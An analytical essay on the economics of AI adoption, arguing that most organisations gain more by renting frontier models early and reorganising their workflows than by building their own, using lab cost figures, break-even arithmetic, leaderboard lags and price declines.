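# Adopting AI early or building frontier models: where organisations gain more

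## The argument and its terms

An organisation can seek an advantage from artificial intelligence (AI) by building its own general-purpose model, in competition with laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or by paying to use their models and adapting its work to suit. A common argument in the economics of AI now is that most organisations gain more by paying and adapting, as long as they do so some months before their rivals. The argument concerns insurers, manufacturers, hospitals and public agencies, and does not cover whether the laboratories earn back what they spend.

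Five premises carry the argument:

1. Building a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, costs more than almost any organisation can recover.
2. What the frontier can do is soon for sale, at falling prices.
3. Organisations use little of what they can already buy.
4. The main obstacles are internal, and removing them takes time and teaches the organisation something lasting.
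5. Being some months earlier is worth more than it costs, even after rivals follow.

High building costs and falling prices are reasons not to build a model, but not yet reasons to adopt AI early. A firm could accept both points, wait two years, and then buy a better tool for less money. The case for adopting early therefore depends on the claim that firms learn something from adoption that a latecomer cannot simply buy. If they do not, the early firm gains some extra months of savings, minus whatever it paid to go first.

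Slow internal change protects a firm that is already ahead, because its rivals will be slow too. But it also means that a firm that starts today may wait a year or more before it is ahead of anyone.

### Leads, levels of use and ways to get a model

Which models count as frontier models changes every few months. In his February 2026 essay *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans counted about half a dozen organisations with competitive models, all roughly equal in ability and overtaking each other every few weeks. A capability lead is the time by which one developer's best model is ahead of another's. An adoption lead is how long before its rivals an organisation puts a given AI capability to productive use. A firm can hold an adoption lead even if all its competitors could immediately rent the same model.

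The word "frontier" causes some confusion because AI sellers also apply it to their customers, who may not have built any models. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* calls the companies furthest along in using AI "frontier firms" and says they have access to the same models as everyone else.

Adoption has three levels. The lowest is access, where the organisation has bought licences but employees may or may not use them. The next is regular use, where employees decide when to use the tool in their ordinary work, and the process around them stays the same. The highest is deep adoption, where the AI is part of a core process and work passes through it without anyone having to choose to use it.

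A target can look ambitious and still belong to the middle level. OpenAI's *Staying ahead in the age of AI* (2025), a guide for business leaders, holds up the drug maker Moderna as an example. Its chief executive told employees to use ChatGPT 20 times a day, a target a company could meet without changing any of its procedures.

Statistics on adoption are hard to compare for the same reason, since a licence, a weekly habit and a rebuilt process can all count as "using AI". *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) tries to isolate the deepest level of adoption among large American companies, using the annual reports they file with the securities regulator, where a materially false statement is illegal. By that measure, 11% of the companies had AI deeply integrated into their business processes in 2025, and a further 10% used it in producing goods or delivering services. Josh Bersin, an analyst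 of the human-resources industry, gives a similar figure in his article *Are Frontier Models Becoming A Commodity?* (June 2026). He says that only about 8% of the more than 200 companies in his firm's research were building real business applications with AI, and that many others buy it as an employee benefit and hope for the best. He does not explain in the article how his firm chose the companies, so the figure is a rough indication at most.

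An organisation can obtain a model in several ways. Renting means paying a developer for access, by subscription or by usage, while the model stays on the developer's or a cloud company's machines. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can run and modify it. An organisation can adapt such a model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data or tasks. It can also use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Building means training a model from the start with the organisation's own data, computing power and researchers. The premise about cost concerns only frontier models, so it does not rule out a firm training a small model for a narrow job.

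Firms also combine these methods. In *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, Satya Nadella (2026) describes a system that Microsoft, the company he runs, built with the consumer-goods maker Unilever to process trade claims, such as a retailer's demand for money owed on a promotion. The team started with a rented frontier model, wrote a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with a standard for a good answer), and collected claims data and records of the system's runs. They then tuned open-weight models until these did about as well on the benchmark, at what Nadella calls a fraction of the cost. He gives no figures, and he is describing his own company's work. His reasoning holds up without figures, because a trade claim does not become harder to process when a laboratory releases a better model. A capability lead therefore benefits the user little in work of this kind, and most of the effort went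 into the test cases and the data.

### Why the purchase is only the start

Economists call a technology general-purpose when it has uses in many industries, keeps improving, and produces most of its benefits through the further changes its users make. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples. Complementary investment is the spending on those changes, including data, skills, redesigned processes and sometimes new buildings.

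Factory electrification shows how much the gains from a new technology can depend on reorganising work around it. A steam-powered factory in the 1890s ran on one large engine, which drove each machine through overhead shafts and belts. Machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with one big motor but kept the shafts and belts, and they gained rather little. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, spread them over a single storey, and stop one without stopping the rest. This took new layouts, retrained workers and often a new building. In 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and their share did not pass half until around 1920. The economic historian Paul David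 made the case famous in 1990, when he used it to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much.

People who urge early adoption of AI like this story, and it does support the premise that the obstacles lie inside the organisation. It is weaker support for adopting early. An owner who electrified early but kept the old shafts spent money on a system he would later tear out, while one who waited could build a new plant with the better layout. The owners who benefited were those who reorganised, and they were not always the first to electrify.

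The workflow is the office equivalent of the ceiling shafts. It is the whole sequence of steps, people and systems that turns a request into a finished result. Nadella observes that limits on human time and attention shaped many workflows, so a firm that automates them unchanged keeps the old limits. Bersin gives examples from human resources. A company that wants to hire faster can buy agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps), but it must then redesign recruitment and change many of the jobs in it. To automate an employee service centre, it must first consolidate its policies and decide who governs the system and who manages the data. His own company's AI product took almost four years to develop. Spending of this kind comes before the returns, so a firm's results can worsen before they improve, a pattern economists call the J-curve.

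Bersin prefers to compare AI models with relational databases, the software in which businesses keep their structured records. In the late 1990s Oracle, Sybase, Informix and others competed on technical features. Over time, he argues, it stopped mattering which one a company used, and attention moved to the applications built on top. One weakness of the comparison is that a database did much the same job from one year to the next, whereas a new AI model may do unaided what last year's application needed special code to do. Bersin responds that model improvement is slowing, and the comparison holds only if he is right. Nadella's version from December holds up better because it doesn't depend on a slowdown. He grants that models keep getting stronger and says they are already capable enough for much everyday office work.

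### Who makes the argument, and what they sell

Bersin sells an AI assistant for human-resources departments, along with training and certification, and his article closes by inviting readers to sign up for all of them. His conclusion that the value of AI lies increasingly in applications and data rather than in the model suits his business. He also says that Nadella agrees with him, citing an interview Nadella gave to the Wall Street Journal that month.

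Nadella set out his own position in an essay of 14 June 2026, *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, which an investment blog reposted in part under the heading *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026). He argues that picking the best model matters less than building a "learning loop" around whatever model the firm uses. The loop consists of the firm's workflows, its knowledge, its private tests of quality and its record of what worked, and each use should improve it. He judges success by whether the firm could switch to another model without losing what the system has learned about its business. Companies that build such a loop early, he writes, will have an advantage "that is hard to replicate", whatever any new model can do. He states the last two premises about as directly as anyone has, but supports them with reasoning and no data.

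Microsoft stands to gain from this advice. Javaid Sofi, writing for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, calls it a case of "commoditize your complement". When something that customers buy alongside your product gets cheaper, they have more left to spend on yours. If models become interchangeable, their makers can no longer charge a premium, and customers' money moves to the computing power and data tools that Microsoft sells through its cloud business, Azure. Azure's revenue passed $75 billion in the 2025 financial year. Sofi notes a complication, which is that Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth some $135 billion after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. He still thinks the advice is worth taking, and would extend it to the cloud provider, which can be just as hard for customers to leave.

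In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, from June 2026, Nadella said that he wanted Microsoft to supply the platform on which every company runs its own learning system. He also said that a firm should not only rent its AI capability but hold some model parameters itself. When the interviewer remarked that such deep customisation was possible only with Microsoft's own models, Nadella agreed.

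The laboratories, which sell the models, also make this case. At Davos in January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a "capability overhang", the gap between what available models can do and what organisations use them for (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had already written in its 2025 report on enterprise AI that models can do far more than most organisations have built into their workflows. Anthropic's *The Enterprise AI Transformation Guide* opens with two figures: 92% of companies plan to invest in AI over the next three years, and 1% believe their investments have reached full maturity. In September 2026 Anthropic published another guide, on moving from pilot to production, with Accenture, a consultancy that sells help with such projects.

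The laboratories earn more when customers use more, and calling the shortfall an overhang attributes it to customers. Evans suspects that OpenAI uses a similar phrase, "capability gap", to avoid admitting that the product does not yet fit what people need. He is mostly thinking of ChatGPT's general users, but a business could fairly ask whether a tool its staff don't use has the same problem. OpenAI also states in its leadership guide that early adopters are growing revenue 1.5 times faster than their peers. Even if the number is right, it does not show that adoption caused the growth, since companies already growing fast have more money and more reason to try new tools.

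Bersin, Microsoft and the laboratories disagree about which layer of the technology customers should spend money on, but they agree that customers should start early. None of them earns anything from a customer who waits a year, so their word should count for least on the premise that an early start repays its cost. OpenAI's remark that leading and lagging firms have the same models deserves more credit, because a company that sells models would rather say that the model makes the difference.

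Some of the writing comes from people with less at stake. In the Stanford study *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) drew lessons from 51 deployments of AI inside organisations. All 51 were successes, so the study can show how adoption works when it succeeds, but not how often it fails or what the failures cost.

### An invented insurer

To compare the premises on one scale, suppose an insurer spends $1 billion a year on office work (handling claims, issuing policies, answering letters and keeping accounts). Suppose also that rented AI could save 5% of that cost once it is part of those processes. Both figures are invented for illustration.

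The saving comes to $50 million a year, so reaching it six months before competitors is worth $25 million to the insurer, minus the extra costs of going early, such as paying more for the model and having to redo work later. The $25 million also assumes that the full saving arrives on the first day, which the history of electrification gives no reason to expect. And the insurer gains only if the hours that the AI frees turn into lower spending or more business, because it saves nothing if employees finish early on the same salary.

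The insurer can already save 5% by renting a model. Suppose that building its own raised the saving to 6%. The extra percentage point would be worth $10 million a year. That gain, plus any rent the insurer no longer had to pay, would have to cover the cost of building the model and replacing it when it fell behind.

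## What it costs to compete with the largest labs

The cost of building a frontier model is hard to find out, because most frontier developers are private or are part of much larger companies. Anthropic is an exception because it had to file its accounts with the American securities regulator to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026.

### Where the money goes

People usually quote the cost of the final training run, the weeks or months of computing that produce the finished model. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek put this at about $5.6 million for its V3 model, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. DeepSeek acknowledged in its report that this figure excluded all the earlier research and experiments.

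The omitted experiments are a large expense. Developers test ideas on smaller models before a long training run, and many of the ideas fail. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of that went to serving customers.

Labs also have to pay for staff and data on top of computing. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Computing and infrastructure made up nearly $10 billion of that, according to the research group Epoch AI (Josh You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Another $2 billion was a non-cash charge for matching employees' gifts to charity. That leaves very roughly $5.5 billion for salaries, data,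 sales and everything else.

Developers also bid against each other for the same people. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Evans points out that a developer can buy specialised data or pay people to make it, but so can every other large developer. Spending on data therefore helps a developer keep up with its rivals more than it helps it get ahead.

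Labs also have to reserve computing power, either at a higher price for short periods or through commitments lasting years. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when its revenue was $17 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on the charity charge and on $5 billion of computing bought under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones. Anthropic also has longer-term commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), which is slightly more than a full year of revenue at the third-quarter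 rate. A newcomer without that revenue must either pay the short-term price or commit to years of computing before it knows whether its model is any good.

Labs face all these costs again with each generation of models, and so far the costs have grown. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in the whole of 2023, less than it now spends in a fortnight. A weak release also hurts a lab quickly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to users' dislike of several new Claude models and to a strong rival from OpenAI.

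### Spreading the cost over many users

Training a model costs the same whether ten people use it or a hundred million do. If a developer spends F a year on training and research, and each use costs a further c to run, the average cost per use is F/n + c, where n is the number of uses that year. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) includes the same relation in a theoretical model of when a firm should give a task to AI instead of an employee, but takes the number of uses as given. For a firm considering building a frontier model, getting enough uses is the main difficulty. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that each brought in $100,000 or more over the past year. A fixed cost of $5 billion spread evenly over those customers comes to about $420,000 each, whereas an insurer building a model for itself would bear the full amount.

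Growth in sales can make computing costs much easier to cover, as Anthropic's accounts show. Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* reports that in 2025 the company took in nearly $4.6 billion and spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, or about $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending less than 60 cents per dollar of revenue, even though its computing bill had risen several times over.

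Mowshowitz reads the filing more optimistically. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so he concludes that it had used very little of its investors' money. This is a fair objection to treating the $895 billion as the cost of entry. But Anthropic could keep most of its investors' money because revenue from customers covered its costs, and a firm that builds a model for its own use has no such revenue.

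Evans compares AI development to chip manufacturing. Transistors became cheaper for decades, while the cost of a leading chip factory doubled about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law. Dozens of companies once made the most advanced chips, and now essentially only TSMC of Taiwan does. He thinks AI could go the same way, with each use getting cheaper while fixed costs drive out all but a handful of developers. But the market could also settle on many models of different sizes, some of them running free on people's own devices.

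The largest technology companies are spending as if scale will matter. In February 2026 Evans put the big four cloud companies' planned spending for the year at $650 billion or more, up from about $400 billion in 2025. By October, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reported planned capital spending of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, or about $740 billion in total. This total overstates the cost of building four frontier models, because Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet's Google rent much of their computing power to other companies, including Anthropic.

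High fixed costs also held back an earlier kind of AI. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li, Fleming and colleagues (2024) studied which tasks American firms could profitably automate with computer vision, software that interprets images. They surveyed people who knew the tasks to learn how accurate a system would have to be, estimated what such a system would cost, and compared that cost with the wages saved. In one example, a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of the working day checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than a custom system costs. Outside farming, they found that only 23% of the wages paid for visual tasks go to work that would be profitable to automate.

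They noted that the share would rise if a supplier offered vision as a service and spread the cost over many firms. Rented general-purpose models now spread the cost this way for much of office work, so the 23% figure is out of date as a guide to what AI can profitably do. A firm considering building alone still faces the bakery's problem.

### Meta's spending and its results

High spending has not been enough to put Meta at the frontier. Its planned capital spending for 2026 is more than three times the roughly $40 billion a year that Anthropic was paying for computing in the third quarter. In October 2026 Meta released its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and claimed the best results so far on agent tasks. But in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 points on its Intelligence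 Index, which combines several benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

The comparison is rough. The score of 44 is for the standard Muse Wonder, not the Full version. Meta's budget covers equipment that will last several years and also runs the feeds and advertising on Facebook and Instagram, whereas Anthropic rents most of its computing from suppliers that pay for construction themselves. Still, it is hard to attribute a 21-point gap to a shortage of funds.

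Newcomers with enough capital have sometimes reached the frontier. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 model led the same index. Meta may return to the frontier too. Evans had already listed it in February as a company that had dropped off "for now", and its low-cost Muse Ember suggests that it can do well among cheaper models. But a firm planning its own frontier model has to allow for the possibility that, like Meta, it will pay the full cost of development and end up with a weaker model than it could have rented.

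### Cheaper training runs

The best evidence against the cost premise comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. He wrote that outside estimates had typically been too high and that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do.

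A run of that size would cost roughly $140 million at DeepSeek's $2 per chip-hour. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in AI data centres since 2023, performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in real training, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. Anthropic uses other chips and pays other prices, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but plenty of large companies could afford it.

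According to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, the limit covers all of training, including reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for good results. Another user replied that the limit applies to "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded it. The Claude model that outscored Meta's by 21 points may therefore not be one of the cheap ones.

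Some of the gains in Kaplan's data came from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A developer that paid only for a bigger first stage would have missed that improvement.

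Not everyone knows the methods that make training runs cheaper, so cheaper runs lower the barrier less than they otherwise would. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Without the same methods, a newcomer would get a worse model from the same 10²⁶ operations.

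A newcomer would have to find or hire its way to those methods, and finding them takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of progress in software is proportional to

L^0.55 × R^0.45

where L is research labour and R is the computing power available for research. Suppose a newcomer hired as many equally good researchers as a leading laboratory but had a hundredth of its research computing. Its progress would run at 0.01^0.45, or about an eighth of the laboratory's speed. To make up the difference with people alone, it would need some 43 times as many of them. The exponents are estimates, and nobody has checked them over so wide a gap. The basic point needs only the assumption that researchers can't get far without experiments.

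Even a published method may be less useful to a small developer than to a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements are worthwhile only in large training runs. He illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵.

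Firms that don't need the very best model can save money by waiting to train their own. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that cost $140 million to train this year would cost about $23 million next year. But the largest labs get the same improvement and use it to train better models, so a newcomer that matches last year's model for less is no closer to the frontier.

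Kaplan's disclosure weakens the premise for a single training run, but much less for total computing costs. Anthropic would have needed more than thirty runs at $140 million each to account for even half of its $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026.

 

Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The barrier to competing is now mostly the research that makes the final training run cheap, rather than the run itself.

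### The break-even

Let F be the yearly cost of keeping a frontier model of one's own, and C the yearly cost of the work it helps with. Let g be the further share of C that it saves beyond what a rented model already saves. Building pays only if gC is greater than F, which means that

C > F/g

If F is $5 billion, an eighth of what Anthropic was spending on computing alone, and g is 1%, the firm needs a cost base of more than $500 billion, compared with the insurer's $1 billion.

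| Yearly cost of the model (F) | Cost base needed if g is 1% | Cost base needed if g is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $140 million (one training run of 10²⁶ operations) | $14 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $5 billion | $500 billion | $100 billion |
| $40 billion (Anthropic's recent yearly rate for computing) | $4 trillion | $800 billion |

The top row assumes that the firm gets the research, the staff and the data for nothing, and the insurer still falls short.

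C includes only the cost of work that the model can do. Walmart spends more than $600 billion a year, but most of that pays for the goods it sells. The formula also assumes that the model performs as planned. If the firm has only an even chance of matching the frontier, the expected saving halves and the cost base it needs doubles, to $1 trillion in the middle row. If it fails, it can go back to renting, but it does not recover F.

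Building its own frontier model would also save the insurer rent, but not enough to justify the cost. Rented AI saves it $50 million a year, so it would never pay more than that in rent. With the extra $10 million from the better model, a frontier model of its own could be worth at most $60 million a year to the insurer.

The calculation is different for Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025. If its own model raised revenue 2.5% above what a rented one could, Meta would bring in an extra $5 billion, before the costs of earning it. Meta may therefore be right to keep trying, even if its first results are poor. The calculation also differs for a small model built for a narrow task, because its F can be thousands of times lower.

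Five hundred insurers of this size could share the cost at $10 million each. Together they would reach the $500 billion and just break even. They would also have created an organisation that spreads one model's cost over many users, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do with far more customers.

The other way to close the gap is to sell the model. The insurer's own use covers at most $60 million of the $5 billion, so sales would have to bring in at least $4.94 billion a year after the cost of serving the buyers. Nearly 99% of the return would come from selling AI, and the insurer would in effect become an AI laboratory that also sells insurance. Its buyers could rent from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google instead, so its model would have to be as good as theirs or cheaper. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts already took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second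 and third quarters. The customers the insurer knows best are other insurers, who have good reason not to send their claims files to a competitor.

### Developers that left the race

Several developers with far more money and expertise than an insurer have given up on frontier models. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023. The following March, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and the remaining company switched to selling AI services to businesses. Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play fictional characters, stopped training large models after Google rehired its founders in August 2024, and built on other developers' models instead. Its interim chief executive told the Financial Times that frontier training had become too expensive even for a well-funded start-up. That same year, Germany's Aleph Alpha moved from building large models to selling software that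 helps companies and governments use them.

Cost was not the only cause in the first two cases, since both companies also lost the people who had built their models. Apple is a clearer example because it could have paid for a frontier model many times over. In January 2026 it announced that its next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year.

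Amazon and Microsoft have only partly withdrawn from competing at the frontier. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), the technology writer M.G. Siegler notes that both chief executives have publicly said they are comfortable with others leading. He points to a report that Amazon is phasing out most of its Nova models, though Amazon says it is still working towards a frontier model. Both companies now want to direct each customer's task to whichever model suits it, sometimes using one of their own where that is cheaper. Siegler is not entirely convinced that they are comfortable letting others lead. Both own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes that position easier to accept, but he expects they would rather own the frontier than depend on someone else if it turns out to matter most.

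## How long a capability lead lasts and what renting a model risks

Renting a model is safe for a company like Apple only if the laboratories stay close in capability, so that several soon sell what one achieves. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the last long lead, topping the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1 held the second-longest lead, which lasted a little over three months.

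The top places now change within weeks. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its Intelligence Index. By 17 November it had fallen to fourth, behind Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Fable kept Anthropic in first place, but OpenAI and Google each sold a model within five points of it.

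Users notice even less difference. On the Arena leaderboard, people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and the site turns their votes into chess-style ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's best model 1,503 points in March 2026 and OpenAI's, in fourth place, 1,481. A 22-point gap means voters would prefer the leader about 53% of the time.

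### How a capability spreads

A rival laboratory is usually the first to match a leading model, often at a lower price. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By mid-July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had scored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol one point below it, at $1.04 a task compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. Developers then fit the same ability into smaller models, which need less computing for each answer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open-weight models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

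Distillation helps weaker models catch up faster. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, keeps the good answers, and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. In January 2025, DeepSeek tested the method by fine-tuning an open-weight model of 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its much larger R1 model. The small model then solved 72.6% of the problems on a hard mathematics exam. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, it solved 47%.

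Developers can also distil a competitor's model, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It is hard to know how much of the Chinese models' progress came from this. Buyers should also know that a distilled model learns best what the questions put to the stronger model covered, so it can do well on familiar tests and worse on unfamiliar work. Outsiders cannot distil a model that a laboratory has not released.

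### How far behind open-weight models are

The most careful overall estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the world's best model is four months, for January to May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and counted the days back to the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results, and treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is lenient, since a model that is probably still worse can pass it. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher central score, the lag grew to six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was about three months by the lenient test.

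More recent comparisons cover narrower skills and show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, and six to seven months in October in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

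The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model towards public questions, and Epoch suspects that open-weight developers do this more. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one also widened, from 3 points to 12, when Artificial Analysis revised its index in October to put 60% of the weight on tests with private questions or answers.

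The 12-point gap understated how far open-weight models trailed, because Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model used for that comparison, did not yet have published weights. The best models available to download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader and below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5.

A firm choosing a model for routine letters has less reason to care about those points. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, which sells industry research by subscription, judged in August that the open-weight GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Their view and the October scores can both be right, because a model that is good enough for last year's paid work can still be far from the best on this year's hardest tests. The insurer should therefore test a candidate model on its own claims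 before relying on any estimate of the lag.

### What a fixed amount of work costs over time

The price buyers pay for a given level of AI capability has fallen rapidly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

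The price falls fastest when a capability is new. Roodman and Bye found that it dropped by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that a developer can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors reach it.

OpenAI's recent models fit that pattern. GPT-6.2 Sol, its mid-priced model, matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, its top model from September, at about 15% of the cost per task. Artificial Analysis published that result on 17 November, roughly ten weeks after Astra came out. A steady 13-fold annual decline would have cut the price by only about 40% in that time. The two models are not equal at everything, however. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than the previous Sol model on an index of coding agents, largely because it left out key facts more often when answering questions about code.

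Other estimates of the yearly fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at five- to tenfold and cites earlier work with estimates ranging from 3.2-fold on one mathematics benchmark to as much as 1,000-fold at some levels of performance.

Suppose that the insurer pays $10 million a year at today's prices to run a fixed set of claims and letters through a rented model. If prices fall by a factor of k each year, the yearly cost after t months is

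$10 million × k^(−t/12)

| Months from now | Yearly cost if prices fall 13-fold a year | Yearly cost if prices fall 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 6 | $2.8 million | $4.5 million |
| 12 | $770,000 | $2 million |
| 18 | $210,000 | $890,000 |

The insurer gets these prices only if it keeps moving to newer and cheaper models, and each move takes engineering work. If it stays with its first model, it pays whatever that model's developer charges.

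### Why the bill can still rise

Few firms keep their workload fixed. If the insurer sends twenty times as much work through the model while the price falls to a thirteenth, its bill rises by about half. Anthropic's customers as a whole have bought more, paying it more than three times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025.

Firms also move up to better models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per unit of text for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous top model. Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna at half the price of their predecessors or less. A customer could have cut its bill that month or more than doubled it, depending on which model its staff picked.

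A model's reasoning setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Most leading models let the user set how much computing goes into reasoning before an answer. In Artificial Analysis's October tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting, for $0.98 a task, and 58 at its highest, for $10.04.

The price of a benchmark answer also excludes the cost of making it safe to use. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out in a comment that real work includes retries, checks and a person who approves the result, and guessed that these costs fall much more slowly. That seems right for claims handling. If an employee has to spend five minutes reviewing each decision, a cheaper model doesn't reduce the cost of that review.

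Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall in prices comes from investors covering the laboratories' losses. If it were a lot, prices could jump when investors stopped doing so. Judging by Anthropic's accounts, this risk looks small. Its operating loss in the third quarter was about 3% of revenue, so slightly higher prices would have covered it if customers had still bought the same amount.

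### Models that laboratories hold back

Laboratories do not sell every model they build, so a new capability may not soon be available to rent. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and to some forty other organisations that maintain important software. Other banks could not rent the same capability.

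Measured gaps are also too small because they exclude restricted models. Epoch's index, which shows a four-month lag, covers only models with enough published test results, so it leaves out the strongest systems inside the laboratories. The unmeasured gap could widen if those systems speed up research on their successors.

When a laboratory does not release a model, though, most firms miss an improvement but do not fall behind their rivals, who cannot use it either. An insurer falls behind only if some other insurers get access first, or if a laboratory uses the model to sell insurance itself. Selective access, as with Mythos, is therefore more worrying than a delay that applies to everyone. It is a greater risk for firms that compete where only the winner profits, as in some kinds of securities trading, than for firms that process claims.

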